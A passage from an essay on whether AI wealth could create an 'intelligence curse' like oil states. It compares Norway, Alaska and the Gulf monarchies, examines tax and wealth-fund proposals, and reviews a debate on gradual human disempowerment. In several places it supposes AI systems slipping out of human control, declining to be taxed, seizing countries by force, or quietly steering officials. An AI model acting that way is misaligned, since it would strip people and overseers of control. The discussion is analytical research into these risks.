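The link between oil and dictatorship probably does not arise because dictatorship causes oil production, since investors avoid badly governed countries. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do. This preference among investors should make oil look better for democracy than it is.

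Latin America is the main exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning which found that the region's oil-rich dictatorships were more likely to become democracies than its other dictatorships. Dunning argues that where wealth is very unequal, the rich fear that democracy will bring heavy taxes, and oil money eases that fear because it can pay for social spending instead. AI wealth would ease that fear only if the public already owned it, because otherwise it would belong largely to the people whom a democratic government would want to tax.

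### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

Norway exports a lot of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. The usual explanation is that its democratic institutions were already decades old when companies found oil there in 1969, whereas the Gulf monarchies grew rich while ruling families held nearly all the power.

Ross's 2001 estimates partly fit this. By these estimates, a country of 20 million people that begins to export $10 billion worth of oil a year loses 0.93 points on the democracy scale within five years if its income per person was $800, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. This shows that rich countries are safer, but not that old institutions make them so. Studies of existing democracies disagree about whether oil stabilises them, has no effect, or harms only the poorer ones with weaker institutions.

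Norway is also a poor test of a state that doesn't need its citizens' work. Oil exports were 13% of its economy in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait. Norway saves most of its oil revenue in a public fund, spends only a small part of the fund each year, and taxes its citizens heavily, so it still needs them to work. Because Norway had both old institutions and a continuing dependence on its workers, we can't tell from its success which one mattered.

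Alaska comes closer. It abolished its income tax in 1980, after oil began to pay for most of the state government, and since 1982 it has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a public fund. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money. Voters then elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature approved less. Alaskans kept their votes and some influence over their dividend. But the state government couldn't have abolished elections anyway, because Alaska is subject to a federal constitution, federal courts and a national army that doesn't depend on Alaskan oil.

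Citizens of the Gulf monarchies get material benefits from the state even though their votes count for little. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, they pay no income tax, and many have comfortable government jobs. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the region, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on wages, housing and benefits. People who might revolt can therefore still extract money, but those who sought power had less success. When protesters in Bahrain demanded it that spring, the monarchy suppressed them with the help of Saudi troops.

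The Gulf economies need workers, but most are foreigners, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the Emirates. These migrants build and run almost everything but have very little influence, because a worker who causes trouble can be sent home and replaced. So people may have no leverage even in an economy that depends on their work, if each of them is easy to replace.

Good institutions can also get worse, so that a town remains a democracy but serves its voters less well. Ross's 2015 review describes a study of Brazilian towns that received windfall payments from the federal government. Their mayors won re-election more often, and candidates for mayor were less educated. A 10% rise in these payments was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption auditors found.

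### The intelligence curse

In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the argument to AI under the name "the intelligence curse". Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that the powerful will have less reason to invest in people once AI does the productive work, just as rulers with oil do. They recommend developing AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them, and spreading control of AI widely.

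Oil states suggest that the curse would reduce citizens' power more reliably than their income. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 paper by Irwin, Wu and Barez, makes the same comparison but overstates it, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oil has made Saudi Arabia far richer than it would otherwise be, and the government has shared enough of the money to keep most citizens comfortable.

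AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because it could replace the doctors, officials and above all soldiers that an oil state still needs, as Kulveit and colleagues warned.

Citizens of a state funded by AI could be better off than those of an oil state in another respect, at least for a while. Oil can't move abroad and in most countries belongs to the state, whereas AI companies are private and can move some of their business abroad. A government that wanted to fund itself from AI would first have to get the money from companies able to resist in court, and it might want voters' support to do that.

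### Public revenue when wages shrink

Most rich countries raise much of their revenue from taxes on work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate how much such a tax could raise as the labour share falls. A higher rate brings in more from each dollar of wages but makes people work less. If a 1% rise in take-home pay makes people work ε% more, then

largest possible revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share).

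The table uses an ε of 0.5. The last column gives the tax on wages a government would need in order to raise 25% of output, roughly what all American taxes raise now.

| Labour share | Rate that raises the most | Most it can raise, as a share of output | Rate needed to raise 25% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% | 42% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% | 83% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% | Impossible |

These are shares of output, and output may grow enormously. If the economy became ten times as large while the labour share fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would still rise by two-thirds, and so would the revenue from a given tax on wages. The government could still afford everything it does today, but its revenue would grow more slowly than the wealth of those who own the machines, and it would have many more people to support.

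**Consumption taxes.** Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption instead while people still do most of the consuming. A worker paid $100 can buy $80 worth of goods under either a 25% sales tax or a 20% wage tax. But the sales tax also falls on owners when they spend their wealth. It doesn't discourage them from investing, because they pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all American taxes would take a consumption tax of about 37.5%.

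A tax on spending would pay for a basic income, but it gives people little leverage. The tax on a meal is the same whether a person or a robot cooks it, so it gives a restaurant no reason to keep its cook. The government would still rely on owners of capital for revenue, because when it taxes the spending of people who live on public payments, it only takes back some of its own money.

**Taxes on AI use.** Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies measure their sales in tokens. With a 10% tax, an AI company would pay 10 cents for every $1 worth of tokens a customer uses. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

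To stop AI companies from under-reporting, data-centre owners would check the companies' token counts. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount based on average use, an idea Irwin, Wu and Barez take from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin, Wu and Barez admit that nobody yet knows how to do the first two steps reliably, and that a company running its own copy of a free model could escape the tax. Large countries might also object, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed its digital companies.

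A more basic problem with the tax as a defence against displacement is that it would apply only to final consumers. Businesses would be exempt because, Korinek and Lockwood argue, taxing what they use makes production less efficient. Someone who asked an AI system to plan a holiday would pay the tax, but an insurance company that replaced its claims staff with AI would not. Irwin, Wu and Barez present token taxes as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to stop favouring machines over workers, yet the exemption covers most of the cases in which a machine replaces a worker. They also say that revenue would hold steady as models became more efficient, because the number of tokens would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but a tax set as a percentage of the price would raise less as the price fell, unless people used correspondingly more AI.

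A tax on businesses' use of AI would slow replacement, like the automation tax that corrects for lost demand. Research by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, cited by Korinek and Lockwood, finds that such taxes can be worth their cost if they steer inventors towards machines that work with people. This tax is the most likely to preserve citizens' leverage, because it keeps their work needed. It stops working once AI has made most labour nearly worthless, so governments would have to adopt it early.

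**Taxing the AI economy itself.** Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest almost all they earn. A consumption tax then raises little, so governments have to tax capital and decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best annual tax rate on the AI economy's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

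Suppose capital is worth 100 and grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 in the first year and leaves 115.2 to grow. A 20% tax gives them 24, but capital then shrinks to 96, and people receive less every year. After about nine years, the lower tax pays them more.

The calculation assumes that people can still collect the tax. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems no longer under human control would allow it. If people are in control, he thinks, taxing AI's owners should be fairly easy, since most countries already tax capital and people may accept the whole system more readily when its winners pay. The 4% figure concerns how people should use their power over the AI economy, and the calculation does not address how they would keep that power.

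A government could also set up a public wealth fund to buy shares in AI companies now. If AI takes over most work, the shares should become very valuable just as tax revenue from wages disappears. If AI disappoints, the shares will earn little, but the government can still tax wages. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see such funds as insurance. This is the best of the proposals for securing income, provided the fund owns the right companies.

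A large government fund could reduce citizens' leverage because the government would need their taxes even less. Ross suggests that dictators may also use such funds to buy support when strong challengers appear. Governments could instead give the shares to people directly, which Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital. Shareholders could sell their shares or vote at shareholders' meetings, and a governor couldn't cut their dividend to balance a budget. But they could also sell too early and end up with nothing.

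### Whether owners keep control

Davidson expects the income from AI to go to its human owners, even if AI systems were paid wages. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it would be so easy to make more AI systems that competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they did earn more, governments could take more than half of it in tax.

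Owners and politicians would also have AI advisers far better than any human ones, and truthful advisers would warn them before it was too late. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so Davidson expects that their leaders could agree on limits. He guesses that everyone losing power while AI systems do what people want is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't.

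Kulveit replied that shares and tax revenue are worth something only as long as a state enforces the owner's claim, so more would depend on the state. Davidson asked why more would depend on it than now, since property already depends entirely on the state. A good answer from Duvenaud's side of the argument is that people would no longer have wages to fall back on. Someone who loses their savings today can still go to work, but without wages everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if the pension stops.

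David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, developed the point in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He compares the future owners of AI to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet saw most of the new wealth go to other people. Allen's figures support this, since rents fell as a share of British national income while profits rose. But the winners were the human owners of a newer kind of property. The example therefore supports owning AI companies instead of land, but gives little reason to think that the owners of AI would lose out to AI.

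Duvenaud's other example is the English monarchy. Its kings once ruled, but their successors lost that power and kept the title. Kulveit points out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, a person might formally own a share of an AI economy without being able to direct it.

One commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and Louis XVI of France was guillotined. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. On this reading, the proper AI comparison is a scenario in which AI systems seize some countries by force and the others then surrender. Kulveit and colleagues contrasted their own hypothesis with this kind of abrupt takeover.

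The objection is right about how the decline began but less convincing about how it continued. The last British monarch to veto a bill was Queen Anne, in 1708. No law removed the veto, but using it became unthinkable. So an owner can gradually lose control while keeping the formal right, though in this case other people had first shown that they could take control by force. Duvenaud concedes that he has no conclusive argument that human owners would lose everything.

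The dispute also depends on whose instructions a government's AI would follow. Kulveit expects it to serve the institution, so that ministers would end up approving decisions they hadn't really made. If it served one person instead, such as a president, that person would become a dictator. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice that they were no longer really making the decisions and change the AI's instructions. They might well notice, but a department that insisted on deciding for itself would be slower than the others, and a government that did so would be slower than its foreign rivals. The two sides mainly disagree about how strong that pressure would be, and neither has measured it.

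Duvenaud expects ordinary citizens to lose political freedom earlier than owners lose their property. If a third of the population had no work, they would have a great deal of time to protest, and AI to help them organise. A government that now tolerates the occasional blocked road might decide that it couldn't tolerate daily ones. It would also have less to lose by restricting people's movements, because it would no longer need them to get to work. People who lived on a fixed public budget would compete for it, too, so each group would have a reason to want the others silenced. (Duvenaud accepts that they could instead campaign together for a larger budget.)

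### The shell game

Kulveit uses the term "shell game" for a pattern he sees in replies to the disempowerment argument. In a shell game, a swindler moves a pea among three cups, and it is never under the one the player picks. An economist, asked how people will live without wages, says that the government will redistribute income. A second person, asked why a government that no longer needs its citizens would do so, says that voters will insist on it. A third, asked what stops AI from shaping what those voters believe, says that people will pay for media that serve them, which they would have to do with the money the economist expected the government to provide.

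Some of Davidson's argument depends on a government that keeps wanting to help people. He expects people to keep control of culture because they keep their wealth, and one of his protections for that wealth is taxation. Korinek and Lockwood's proposals depend on such a government too, although Korinek and Lockwood are writing about taxes and don't claim to explain why it would keep wanting to help.

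It isn't inherently fallacious to argue that institutions support each other. Courts protect property today, property owners pay taxes, and taxes pay for courts. Davidson reasonably asks why the economy, the state and culture, which now serve people tolerably well, wouldn't help each other continue to do so. Kulveit's account also relies on mutual dependence, with each system failing partly because another has failed.

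When people lose their wages, they also lose much of their influence over the government that is supposed to replace those wages. It no longer depends on their taxes, their strikes no longer threaten it, and it may not need them as soldiers. Only their voting power is unaffected at first. An argument that assumes the government will look after people is therefore incomplete unless it explains what would make the government do so. Oil states suggest that many governments would still pay, out of habit, generosity or fear of unrest, but would be much less willing to share power.

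The charge is weaker against Davidson's central claim. Truthful AI advisers would be a protection outside the circle, if companies can build them and people choose to use them. When Davidson says somebody will keep control, he means the few who own the AI or run the state, and he agrees that everyone else could lose their influence.
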